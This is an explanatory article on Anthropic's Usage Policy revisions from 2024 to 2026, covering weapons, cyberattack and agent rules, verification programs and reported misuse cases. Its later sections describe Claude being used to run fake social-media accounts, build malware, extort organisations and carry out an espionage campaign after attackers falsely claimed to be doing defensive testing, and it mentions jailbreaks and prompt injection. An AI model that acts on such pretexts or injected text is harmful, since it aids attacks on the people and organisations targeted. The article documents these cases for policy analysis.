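# Anthropic's August 2025 Usage Policy update: the rules on weapons, cyberattacks and AI agents

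## What is Anthropic's Usage Policy, and what did the August 2025 revision change?

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of language models. Individuals use Claude through apps, and businesses build it into their own products. Both must follow Anthropic's Usage Policy, also called the Acceptable Use Policy or AUP, which lists the uses that Anthropic forbids and sets conditions on certain uses that it allows. On 15 August 2025 Anthropic announced a revision, which took effect on 15 September and remained in force until 12 November 2026. The revision made the rules on weapons and on attacks against computers more specific and loosened other rules, most clearly those on political content.

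### A contract and its enforcement

The policy is binding because it is part of a contract. Individual users accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the policy, by using the service. Anthropic (2024) incorporated the policy by reference into its March 2024 terms for business customers who use Claude through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and kept the right to update it. Anthropic can therefore change what its customers may do by editing the policy alone.

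The September 2025 version of the policy covered anyone able to submit inputs to Anthropic's products, including through authorized resellers, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The version that replaced it, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), lists the groups it covers: people who use the apps, developers and businesses that connect their software to Claude, customers of cloud providers and resellers, and the end users of products with Claude inside. If a bank runs a help chatbot on Claude, the policy applies to both the bank and the customers who use the chatbot. Anthropic may make exceptions for certain government customers by signing contracts that tailor the restrictions to their public mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate.

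The Usage Policy governs what people do with Claude. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what Anthropic does about dangerous capabilities in its models, and Claude's constitution describes how the model should behave. A user can break the Usage Policy even when Claude complies with the request.

Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for violations and acts on them. Under the September 2025 version of the policy, it could block or modify Claude's output when a request broke the rules. If Anthropic learned of a violation, it could slow, restrict, suspend or terminate the user's access. The information Anthropic can see depends partly on how a customer accesses Claude. Under the March 2024 terms for Vertex AI, Anthropic received usage data for checking compliance, such as the volume of a customer's requests, but those data excluded the customer's content.

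The penalties have changed between versions. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), the first text on Anthropic's list, included three possible responses, which were a warning, an adjustment of the user's safety settings, and suspension. The June 2024 version dropped the warning, and the November 2026 version restored it. The November 2026 version also lets Anthropic respond when it suspects that a user may have broken the rules, whereas it previously had to learn that the user had done so. A customer can therefore lose access before anyone has established a violation. However, under the same version, a blocked output no longer counts, by itself, as a sign of wrongdoing. Neither the June 2024 nor the November 2026 version specifies how much evidence Anthropic needs or which violation leads to which penalty.

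### From the June 2024 version to the November 2026 version

Rijo counts five versions of the policy, with effective dates of 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. Here, "June 2024 version" means the one dated 6 June.

That version gave the policy its present name and structure. The 2023 text had listed prohibited uses for everyone and further prohibitions for businesses, and had set some extra requirements for firms that gave legal, medical or financial advice. Anthropic described the new text in a support article, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, as a refinement that separated out high-risk uses and added disclosure duties. The resulting *Usage Policy* (2024) has three parts.

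The first part, the Universal Usage Standards, contains prohibitions that apply to every user and every use. Its twelve sections cover subjects ranging from children's safety and critical infrastructure to fraud and sexually explicit content. The second part, the High-Risk Use Case Requirements, sets two conditions for using Claude in law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically generated journalism. A qualified professional must review advice or decisions that directly affect individuals, and the business must tell its customers or end users that it relies on Anthropic's services. The third part, the Disclosure Requirements, requires operators of customer-facing chatbots and of products for minors to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, whether or not the use is high-risk.

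This structure relaxed some earlier rules. In 2023 Anthropic had forbidden businesses to use Claude for automated decisions about a person's eligibility for credit, a job or a home. From June 2024 businesses could use Claude in such decisions if a professional reviewed the outcome. So before August 2025 Anthropic had already begun to replace bans on whole subjects with rules about how people use Claude within them, and the 2025 revision extended this approach to politics.

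Anthropic gave users a month's notice of that revision, from 15 August to 15 September 2025. It announced the next revision on 8 October 2026, in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and put it into effect on 12 November. The company described most of those later changes as clarifications of existing rules. The universal prohibitions grew from twelve sections in June 2024 to fourteen in September 2025 and fifteen in November 2026, though a longer list is not necessarily stricter, as the political rules show. Separate changes to the consumer terms and privacy policy in late August 2025 let Anthropic train models on users' chats unless they opted out, as Wheeler (2025) describes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

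### The August 2025 announcement

In its announcement, *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic gives four reasons for the revision: user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and its own enforcement priorities. All except regulatory developments are easy to match with particular changes. The post mentions no law or regulator and ties none of the changes it describes to a legal requirement.

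The post opens with cybersecurity and AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools, for example to run commands or operate a browser. Anthropic says it added a section on compromising computers, networks and infrastructure in response to its own agent products and to misuse it had documented in a March 2025 report. The addition therefore reflects both product changes and enforcement priorities. Anthropic also published a Help Center article, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which gives examples of forbidden uses of agents but does not replace the policy.

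The August 2025 revision clearly loosened the rules on political content. The June 2024 version prohibited using Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or to lobby officials on legislation or policy, even if the content was truthful. Anthropic confirmed this in a 2024 summary of its election rules, which lists campaigning and lobbying as prohibited uses separate from misinformation. Read literally, the rule barred a charity from using Claude to draft a truthful letter to a legislator about a bill.

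In its August post, Anthropic says users had complained that this blanket approach got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The September 2025 version accordingly restricted political content only if it deceived people, disrupted a democratic process or singled out voters by their data. It prohibited lobbying only where it relied on false or fabricated information, so the charity could now write its letter. It also prohibited synthetic media that deceive voters, political movements that misrepresent their source or scale, and the targeting of individual voters based on personal profiles.

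Anthropic called the original ban appropriate given the unknown risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes, and said those risks remain prominent. Its case for the change is that a blanket ban blocked too much legitimate use. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on quantities missing from the post, such as how much legitimate work the old rule had blocked, or how much honest but mass-produced persuasion the new one would allow.

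Rijo found that the November 2026 version, which concentrates on deception, intimidation and disruption, no longer contains the ban on personalized vote or campaign targeting. Over three versions, Anthropic first prohibited political advocacy as such, then prohibited deceptive advocacy and individual targeting, and finally dropped the separate rule on targeting. The underlying dispute is whether a truthful message becomes objectionable when a machine tailors it to one voter's profile. In August 2025 Anthropic's answer was yes, since it grouped targeting with activity that is "misleading or invasive". Its later text contains no general rule to that effect.

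The third change concerned law enforcement, and Anthropic said it altered only the language. The June 2024 version had prohibited all official law enforcement applications except back-office work, such as training, document summaries and accounting, and data analysis in missing-person cases. Anthropic acknowledged that these exceptions sometimes made it hard to tell what was allowed. For example, it was unclear whether translating a witness interview for detectives counted as back-office work.

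The available wording partly supports Anthropic's claim. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes three clauses of the September 2025 version, on determinations in criminal justice, tracking people without their consent, and identifying content for a government to censor. All three appear word for word in the June 2024 version. But the section heading, which had referred to "Law Enforcement" purposes in general, now referred to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes", which implies that other law enforcement purposes were permitted. The general ban had certainly gone by November 2026. The *Usage Policy* in force since then prohibits specific police uses, including predictive policing and suggestions about whom to investigate or arrest, as well as any application that impairs civil liberties.

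The phrase "does not change what is allowed or prohibited" is probably too strong as a description of the two texts. An unmentioned use is forbidden under a general ban with exceptions but allowed under a list of specific bans. If the September 2025 version already used a list of specific bans, as its heading suggests, the translated interview went from doubtful to permissible. Anthropic may well have allowed such work all along, in which case the revision changed nothing in practice.

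The last change in the post narrowed the high-risk requirements. Anthropic said that more businesses were now using Claude, and that human review and disclosure applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing, not when one business dealt with another. It called this a clarification. That is largely fair for human review, which the June 2024 version had already limited to content for consumers or the general public and to decisions about an individual. But the duty to disclose the use of AI had covered a business's "customers or end users", and a customer can be another company, so the revision removed an obligation for suppliers that sell only to other firms.

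The phrase "consumer-facing" also fits some of the listed uses badly. If an employer has Claude rank job applications for its own recruiters, no consumer sees the output, but it helps decide whether a person gets work. The June 2024 version clearly required human review of such decisions, while the August post leaves it unclear whether review is still required. The November 2026 version resolves this by making the rules apply regardless of who sees the output. Anthropic now requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure to the individual concerned, whenever a business uses Claude to recommend a decision in one of eleven named areas, which include ranking job candidates. Journalism is no longer in the high-risk category.

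Anthropic presented its announcement as a summary of some of the changes. It covered the new freedom to write about politics but left out the change to the weapons rule. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page that tracks the policy's terms, reproduces clauses from the September 2025 version that name biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives.

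## What does the weapons rule forbid that the old one did not?

The June 2024 version had one clause on weapons, in a section that also dealt with controlled drugs, human trafficking and prostitution. The clause forbade users to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or anything else meant to hurt or kill people.

Four clauses replaced the old rule in September 2025. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, a March 2026 record, reproduces them. One covers producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons. Another covers weaponization, which means turning a dangerous material into a usable weapon, and the processes for delivering a weapon to its target. A third covers getting around regulatory controls to acquire weapons or their precursors, the materials used to make them. The last forbids users to synthesize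 or develop high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or their precursors, "including modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures".

The November 2026 version has six clauses. The table sets the three texts side by side.

| Subject | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making weapons | Producing, modifying, designing | The same | Also developing and testing |
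| Trade | Marketing or distributing any weapon | Illegally acquiring weapons | Illegally acquiring, selling or transferring weapons |
| Regulatory controls | No separate rule | Getting around them to acquire weapons or precursors | Getting around them to acquire or transfer weapons |
| Delivery and use | No separate rule | Weaponization and delivery processes | Targeting and fire-control software, armed drones, delivery systems |
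| CBRN weapons | Only under the general wording | Synthesis or development, precursors, evasion of detection or treatment | Also acquisition, operation, testing, deployment and changes to biological or chemical agents |
| Explosives | "Explosives" | "Explosives" and "high-yield explosives" | "Explosives" and "explosive or improvised explosive devices" |

### Were CBRN weapons newly forbidden?

The old clause already covered CBRN weapons, though only the 2025 text names them. The Verge compared the two wordings in August 2025 in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*. A nuclear bomb is a weapon, and a nerve agent is at the very least a dangerous material designed to kill, so anyone who used Claude to design either in 2024 broke the policy.

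The new clause mostly added borderline cases. The clearest are precursors, many of which have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and also a precursor of mustard gas. Under the June 2024 version, a user could have argued that an industrial chemical was never "designed to cause harm", and Anthropic would have had to show what the user meant to do with it. That argument became much weaker once the policy named precursors. The clause may even be too broad, since it applies regardless of the user's purpose. Read literally, it stops an ink manufacturer's chemist from using Claude to synthesize a legal ingredient. Anthropic presumably never meant that, but the text leaves that decision to Anthropic.

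The words about evasion add less than they seem to. Anthropic's 2024 clause already forbade users to modify a weapon for any purpose, and making a pathogen weapon resistant to a vaccine is one way of modifying it. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development* credits the words with closing a loophole found in some other companies' policies, and those policies may indeed have one.

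A named category is probably most useful in enforcement. A general ban on weapons covers hunting knives and plague bacteria with the same wording. With a separate clause, the Safeguards Team can tell a suspended customer which rule it applied, and Anthropic can match the rule to its automated filters for CBRN requests.

### Marketing, distribution and "high-yield" explosives

The revision also dropped the verbs "market" and "distribute", and the only dealing in weapons that the new clauses mentioned was illegal acquisition. From September 2025, the weapons clauses no longer barred a licensed gun shop from using Claude for its catalogue, which the June 2024 version had prohibited.

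The new wording mentioned illegal buying but not illegal selling, though. Anthropic fixed this in November 2026 by adding illegal sales and transfers. Lawful marketing stayed outside the ban, so its exclusion in 2025 looks deliberate, or at least Anthropic was content to keep it out.

None of the four clauses of September 2025 defines "high-yield". The phrase is standard in American defence planning, where the abbreviation CBRNE adds high-yield explosives to the CBRN list, and it suggests bombs that could kill many people at once. But the clause gives no size of charge or type of explosive, so it was unclear whether a car bomb counted. This mattered little in practice, because the clause on producing weapons already covered explosives designed to harm people, whatever their power.

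### ASL-3 and the missing explanation

Anthropic explained none of these changes when it announced the revision. The Verge noted that Anthropic's August 2025 post left out the weapons rule. The company may have thought a clarification of the CBRN rule needed no comment, but that would not explain why it didn't mention lifting a ban on arms marketing.

One possible reason for the CBRN clause is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. Some of the safeguards protect the model against theft. Others make it harder to get the model's help with CBRN weapons, including through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it applied them as a precaution because it could no longer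 rule that out.

The revised policy followed three months later and named the same four kinds of weapons. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, but the August post does not mention ASL-3. The new wording also covers high-yield explosives and illegal purchases of ordinary firearms, which lie outside the CBRN focus of ASL-3. The Usage Policy also applies to every Claude model, including those that Anthropic released without ASL-3 safeguards.

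The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help, while the policy lets Anthropic act against the person who sought it, even if the safeguards fail.

### The November 2026 clauses

In the current version, Anthropic forbids users to develop or operate software or components for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Fire control means the calculations and commands that aim and fire a weapon. Another clause forbids users to arm drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform.

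Anthropic did give a reason for these additions. In a post of October 2026, it attributed the update partly to new patterns of misuse in weapons development, which it had documented in a threat intelligence report the month before. According to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), which covered that report, Anthropic had blocked work on missiles, drones and weapons software in Yemen, Russia and China. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), which relays an article in The Verge, adds that the company had found several attempts to use Claude to build guidance or control software for weapons. The clause on targeting software closely matches these cases.

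Anthropic blocked the work before the new text existed, so it evidently thought the earlier wording gave it sufficient grounds. This supports the company's description of the update, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, summarizes as mostly a clarification of what Anthropic already enforced. Cornelißen sensibly cautions developers that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold them to it. Explicit wording does not keep determined users out, however. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, took the September report as evidence that hostile actors use commercial American AI services despite the safeguards.

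Some of the new wording broadens the weapons rule. The word "operate" extends it to cover using a weapon as well as building one. In 2024, using Claude to fire a weapon at a person would have broken the rule against facilitating violence instead. The general clause used to describe systems designed to cause "harm to or loss of human life", and it now describes systems designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force". A device that only destroys empty buildings or other machines fits the new description much better than the old one.

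The rule also drops the phrase "high-yield explosives". Its CBRN clause now refers to "explosive or improvised explosive devices", so a bomb's power no longer matters. A pipe bomb has a small yield, but it now comes under the same clause as a chemical weapon. The earlier versions covered it only through their general wording.

The largest extension may be in biology. In September 2025, the wording on evading medical countermeasures applied to weapons and their precursors. The November 2026 version covers any biological or chemical agent, whether or not it is a weapon. It forbids users to design, alter or test one in order to "adjust or optimize" how deadly, contagious, virulent or hard to treat it is. There is good reason for this change, because dangerous work on a pathogen can look like ordinary research until a late stage, and the people doing it may be professionals. CBS News' *Anthropic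 says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development", a much lower standard than proof that they were building a weapon.

But "adjust" covers a change in either direction. A vaccine developer who weakens a virus is adjusting its virulence, and on a literal reading the clause forbids this. The section on computer attacks ends with an exception for authorized security research, but the weapons section has no equivalent for medicine. Researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which can give a laboratory access to answers that the filters would otherwise block. An exception in the clause itself would be clearer, because researchers could see from the policy that the work is allowed.

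These rules are the default for ordinary customers, but Anthropic can vary them by contract for some government customers. Its negotiations with the Pentagon stalled on two points, one of which was fully autonomous weapons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban the development, procurement or use of weapons in one line, which mentions both conventional weapons and CBRNE. That line is easier to remember than Anthropic's six clauses, but it gives a developer less help with borderline work, such as work on a component or a precursor.

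### Three cases under the three texts

Suppose a licensed arms manufacturer asks Claude to write a sales brochure for a rifle. The June 2024 version clearly prohibited this because the company was marketing a weapon. The weapons clauses of September 2025 do not cover it, since a brochure neither produces a rifle nor helps anyone acquire one illegally. The November 2026 version also allows it if the sale is legal, and states that the policy does not categorically exclude any industry, though each use must still follow the rules. So the company may use Claude to advertise the rifle but not to design it. If the brochure were part of an offer to a buyer under an arms embargo, the ban on illegal sales would apply.

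All three versions of the policy forbid software that aims a drone's weapon, each more clearly than the last. Under the 2024 version, the case for forbidding it was that the drone, the gun and the code together form a system designed to kill, though a developer might have argued that code is not a weapon. The clause on weaponization and delivery strengthened that case in September 2025, and the November 2026 version mentions targeting software explicitly. General-purpose components are less clear, because a program that keeps a camera pointed at a moving animal could also keep a gun pointed at a moving person. The clause applies if the developer built the program for a weapon. A wildlife filmmaker may therefore use Claude to write the tracking code, but a drone manufacturer may not use Claude to adapt it for a gun.

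The last case is a safety manual for quarry blasting, with chapters on storing charges, clearing the site and dealing with misfires. Its author does not produce, design or sell explosives, so the June 2024 clause does not apply. The September 2025 clauses do not apply either, even if the charges count as high-yield, because nobody is synthesizing or developing them. One could also argue under both texts that a charge for breaking rock is not designed to hurt people.

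That last argument no longer works in November 2026, because a blasting charge is designed to deliver destructive force. The new version also forbids users to "operate" or "plan the deployment of" explosive devices. A quarry charge with its detonator is an explosive device in the ordinary sense, and a blasting plan specifies where to place each charge and when to fire it. The section's heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", suggests that Anthropic had bombs in mind, and the company would be unlikely to suspend a quarry over a safety manual. Still, the manual is safest under the two older texts. A quarry engineer who wants Claude to calculate the actual charges has to rely on the heading and on Anthropic's good sense.

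## What do the cyber and agent rules forbid, and why did Anthropic link them?

Unlike the weapons rule, which depends mostly on what a person makes, the rules on computer attacks depend mostly on whose computer it is, because criminals and hired security testers use many of the same tools. In September 2025 Anthropic put most of the computer-attack rules in one section. It announced them together with guidance on AI agents, although the rules and the guidance cover different subjects.

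### Where the June 2024 version kept its cyber rules

Anthropic's June 2024 policy had its two main cyber rules in the section on privacy and identity. The first forbade users to "compromise security or gain unauthorized access to computer systems or networks", including through spoofing (posing as a trusted person or machine) and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The second forbade violating the security, integrity or availability of any network, device or software application. The 2023 policy had nearly the same two clauses among its rules on abusive or fraudulent content.

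The section on fraud banned content for malware only if it could cause direct financial or psychological harm. The section on critical infrastructure prohibited unauthorized access to systems such as voting machines and healthcare databases.

In 2024, these rules already prohibited ordinary hacking, such as using Claude to break into a stranger's server. But "unauthorized" applied to "access" and not to "compromise security", and the clause on security, integrity and availability did not mention permission. Read literally, both clauses applied to a consultant who broke into a client's network at the client's request. Anthropic almost certainly didn't intend that, since "violate" suggests wrongdoing, but the rules didn't say so. They also didn't mention looking for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) without exploiting them.

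### The September 2025 section

The new section, "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems", barred users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization. This was stricter than the old text in one respect, because looking for a flaw now required permission even if the user never exploited it. The section was also more lenient in making clear that the owner's consent was enough. In its August 2025 post, Anthropic said it still supported the discovery of vulnerabilities with that consent.

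The rules on malware and on tools for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working, had no such condition. The malware rule also no longer depended on direct financial or psychological harm. The infrastructure section still had a separate clause on unauthorized access to critical systems, and its wording, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, was almost the same as in 2024.

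The November 2026 version draws the same distinction across eight clauses. In six of them, Anthropic makes the offence depend on a lack of authorization:

- discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities
- gaining access to a system, or more control over it than the owner has granted
- making or installing tools that intercept communications or monitor devices
- developing hidden remote-access tools that work below a system's normal security, for example in its firmware
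- creating automated tools that compromise many systems at once
- bypassing controls such as login systems and monitoring software

The other two clauses cover malware and denial-of-service attacks, including tools for running botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Neither clause itself makes an exception for consent.

It is fair to ban malware and traffic floods even when the target's owner consents, because malware can spread to machines whose owners did not agree to the test, and a flood of traffic passes through other people's networks. But security firms write hostile code to check whether their defences catch it, and companies flood their own servers to see how much traffic they can take. Under a ban without a consent condition, these firms have to argue that their code is not really malicious.

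### Why Anthropic linked cyberattacks to agents

In the year before the announcement, Anthropic released two products that let Claude take actions as well as give advice. Claude Code can read files and run commands on a developer's machine, and computer use lets Claude operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Many of the leading coding agents also ran on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said these capabilities brought new risks, including large-scale abuse, malware creation and cyberattacks.

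Anthropic did not explain how agents raise these risks, but they probably do so by letting an attacker work with less skill and spend less time on each victim. A chatbot can write an attack script, but a person then has to run it, read the error message, ask for a correction and pick the next target. An agent can do all of that itself. This argument is strongest for scaled abuse, where human labour is the main limit, and weaker for malware, because a chatbot can write malicious code without running anything.

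As evidence, Anthropic pointed to its first threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, which is labelled March 2025 but came out on 23 April. The report describes four cases, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved in each.

The case Anthropic found most novel was a commercial influence operation that ran more than 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote posts in character for these accounts and decided when each should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though no post went viral.

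Another customer, whom Anthropic considered sophisticated, was collecting leaked usernames and passwords for internet-connected security cameras to break into them. Claude rewrote the customer's scraping toolkit and helped build systems to process stolen login data from Telegram channels. The people running a recruitment scam aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe used Claude to make clumsy English read like a native speaker's. A user with little coding skill progressed from simple scripts to a graphical program that generated malware designed to escape detection. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone had successfully used the camera tools, the scam or the malware against real victims.

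Agents played little part in these cases. Claude decided what to do next only in the influence operation, which Anthropic called semi-autonomous, and which involved political manipulation rather than an attack on computers. In the camera and malware cases, Claude worked as a programmer's assistant. The case studies mention neither Claude Code nor computer use.

The report is therefore good evidence for a clear rule on malware, but much weaker evidence that agents had already made cyberattacks worse. Anthropic predicted that semi-autonomous abuse would grow as agents improved, and was soon proved right when it described an attacker who had Claude Code scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. Writing the rule before such cases arrived was sensible, because an attacker with a capable agent could do a lot of damage while the company waited for proof.

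### The guidance on agents

The Help Center article that came with the revision groups forbidden uses of agents under four headings. Surveillance and unauthorized data collection includes tracking people's online activity without notice or consent, and building profiles of them from protected or sensitive characteristics. Harmful content includes websites that imitate legitimate ones, phishing, and impersonating people without their consent.

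The longest list, scaled abuse, includes spamming crisis helplines, manipulating online polls, faking clicks and likes, filing abuse reports in bulk, and overwhelming servers with traffic. The last heading, unauthorized system access or manipulation, covers installing backdoors, running commands meant to exploit a system, making unauthorized payments, and getting into someone else's account with their stored password.

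Most of these examples apply rules that Anthropic already had. Its 2024 policy prohibited spam, phishing, coordinated harassment and tracking people without their consent, whether a person or an agent carried them out. Only the last heading and the example about overwhelming servers overlap much with the new cyber section. That section also applies when no agent is involved, although Neowin took it to be specifically about agents. Asking for ransomware in an ordinary chat breaks it, as does sending Claude Code to install the ransomware.

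Anthropic calls the article's examples "non-exhaustive illustrations", so an agent can break the policy in a way the article never mentions. Some examples are also broader than the rules they illustrate. The article lists any use of facial recognition software by an agent, while the June 2024 policy prohibited facial recognition when it tracked people or collected their data without permission. The article therefore appears to forbid an agent from sorting a family's photographs by face with everyone's consent, although the 2024 rules do not. The policy should prevail because the article does not replace it, but a developer who reads only the article would not know that.

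The two texts also differed on malware. The article forbade agents to install it "without authorization", a condition missing from the policy's malware clause. Perhaps Anthropic saw a difference between writing malware and installing it on a consenting owner's machine, but it gave no explanation.

### A tester with three jobs

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Suppose one of these testers uses Claude Code for three jobs. She tests a client's network with written permission, looks for flaws in an open-source program running on her own machine, and probes a stranger's server without permission.

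| Job | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's network | Probably allowed | Allowed, but attack code was doubtful | Allowed |
| Open-source program on her machine | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Stranger's server | Breaking in forbidden, looking for flaws unclear | Both forbidden | Both forbidden, unless the owner invites such research |

The September 2025 rule on vulnerabilities poses little problem for testing the client's network, since the client has authorized the test. The tester's tools are harder to square with the policy, because a realistic test may need a program that installs itself quietly and opens a connection out of the network, and a criminal would use much the same code. She could argue that code written for a consenting client is not malicious, but the malware clause did not include that distinction.

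In November 2026 Anthropic added "Without Authorization" to the section's heading and an exception at its end. The section no longer prohibits legal security research, testing or "tool development" on systems that the user owns, operates or has the owner's authorization to work on. Because the exception applies to the whole section, it also covers the clauses on malware and denial of service. This is the most useful change for security testers, who can now show a nervous client or employer a sentence that permits their work.

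Her permission covers only the client's systems. If Claude Code follows a connection from the client's network to a supplier's server and starts testing it, nobody has authorized that attack. The November 2026 version makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents comply, including when the agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems. That is reasonable when the tester chose the targets and could have restricted the agent. It is harsher when someone hijacks the agent with hidden text on a web page, known as prompt injection, because the clause makes no exception for such cases.

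In September 2025, the open-source job raised the separate question of who counts as the "system owner." She owns the machine, but volunteers wrote the program and many other people run copies of it. If whoever wrote an application owns it, she would have needed the volunteers' permission. The better reading is that the owner of the machine decides, since her tests affect nobody else's copy. The November 2026 exception for systems that a user owns or operates supports that reading.

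All three versions forbid her to break into the stranger's server. From September 2025 she may not look for vulnerabilities there either, even if she intends to report them. This is a real drawback, because outsiders sometimes find a flaw before the owner does. The November 2026 version reduces the drawback by allowing research within an authorized bug bounty program, where an organization pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or under a published policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. If the stranger has neither, she has to ask permission first.

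### Blocked researchers and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's automated safeguards also affected legitimate researchers. The tester's commands may look the same in all three jobs, and they don't prove that a client signed a contract. A filter strict enough to stop the attack on the stranger will therefore sometimes stop the authorized test.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that researchers whom Claude blocked had to restart their sessions from scratch, which one of them called "absolutely obnoxious". Anthropic acknowledged that its new protections might flag legitimate defensive work, and offered a form to request an exemption. Tim Becker argued that the blocks mostly affect defenders, because serious attackers run their own models and would not waste a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker, by typing it into a public service.

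Becker may be right about zero-days, but the wider claim is too strong. Anthropic's report had described the customer who wanted to break into security cameras as sophisticated, yet that customer still used Claude. The blocks stop some attackers as well as defenders, so the useful question is how quickly a defender can get past them.

Anthropic responded with the Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts the safeguards for approved security professionals. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic invited vulnerability researchers, penetration testers and red-teamers (who simulate attacks) to join, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. The program at first had one level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* distinguished work with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting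 vulnerabilities, from work that was almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic blocked both by default and lifted the block for approved professionals only on the first.

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access is open to individuals and organizations, and covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access is open only to organizations, and covers authorized penetration testing and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access is for organizations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has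 slowed Red Team reviews.

The tester may find the program's requirements harder to meet than the policy's. Her work on the client's network falls under Red Team Access, so she cannot apply as an individual. A testing firm needs a credential such as a recent credit for a published vulnerability or a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, among other requirements. An approved firm may use its access only on its own systems until Anthropic separately approves its service to clients. Claude may therefore refuse to do the job for a freelancer who works alone and lacks the credentials, even if she has written permission and complies with the Usage Policy.

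Her open-source work is easier. Anthropic said in October 2026 that everyone could use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. Code written by others may not count as her own, but she can apply for Defense Access as an independent researcher. That would help her confirm a flaw, but developing a full exploit falls under the Red Team tier.

No tier allows her to attack the stranger's server, because the Usage Policy still applies in full to everyone in the program. The program is also stricter than the policy in places. It prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier, even when a client asks her to flood its own server as a test, which the policy's exception appears to allow. She also can't use a jailbreak to get around a mistaken block, because the policy forbids that without prior authorization from Anthropic, even if the client agrees to it.

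## How was the revision received, and how have its rules been applied?

### Coverage in August 2025

The revision attracted little attention when Anthropic announced it. News sites covered it, but very few security researchers, lawyers or policy analysts seem to have responded publicly by name. Anthropic's post received two points in reader voting on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One reason may be that the new bans looked minor, since the old rules already covered nuclear bombs and ordinary hacking.

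The most useful article was Emma Roth's *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, in The Verge. Roth compared the old and new texts and found an unannounced change to the weapons rule. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* retells Roth's article and uses the same quotation from the old rule, so it isn't an independent assessment.

Neowin led with AI agents and mistook the new section on computer attacks for a rule about them.

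A more serious mistake appears in *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), an online summary of The Verge's article. It lists discovering vulnerabilities among the banned uses without mentioning that this is allowed with the system owner's consent. A penetration tester who read only the summary would have thought her job was banned.

### Attacks with Claude Code

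In late August 2025, before the new version took effect, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, which the June 2024 rules already allowed, and built an automated filter to catch similar activity.

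In mid-September 2025, just as the revised policy took effect, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. In its November report, it estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the campaign.

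The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. This lie made no difference under the policy, because no system owner had agreed to any test. But Claude could not check the claim when it carried out the commands, which is the main weakness of a rule based on authorization.

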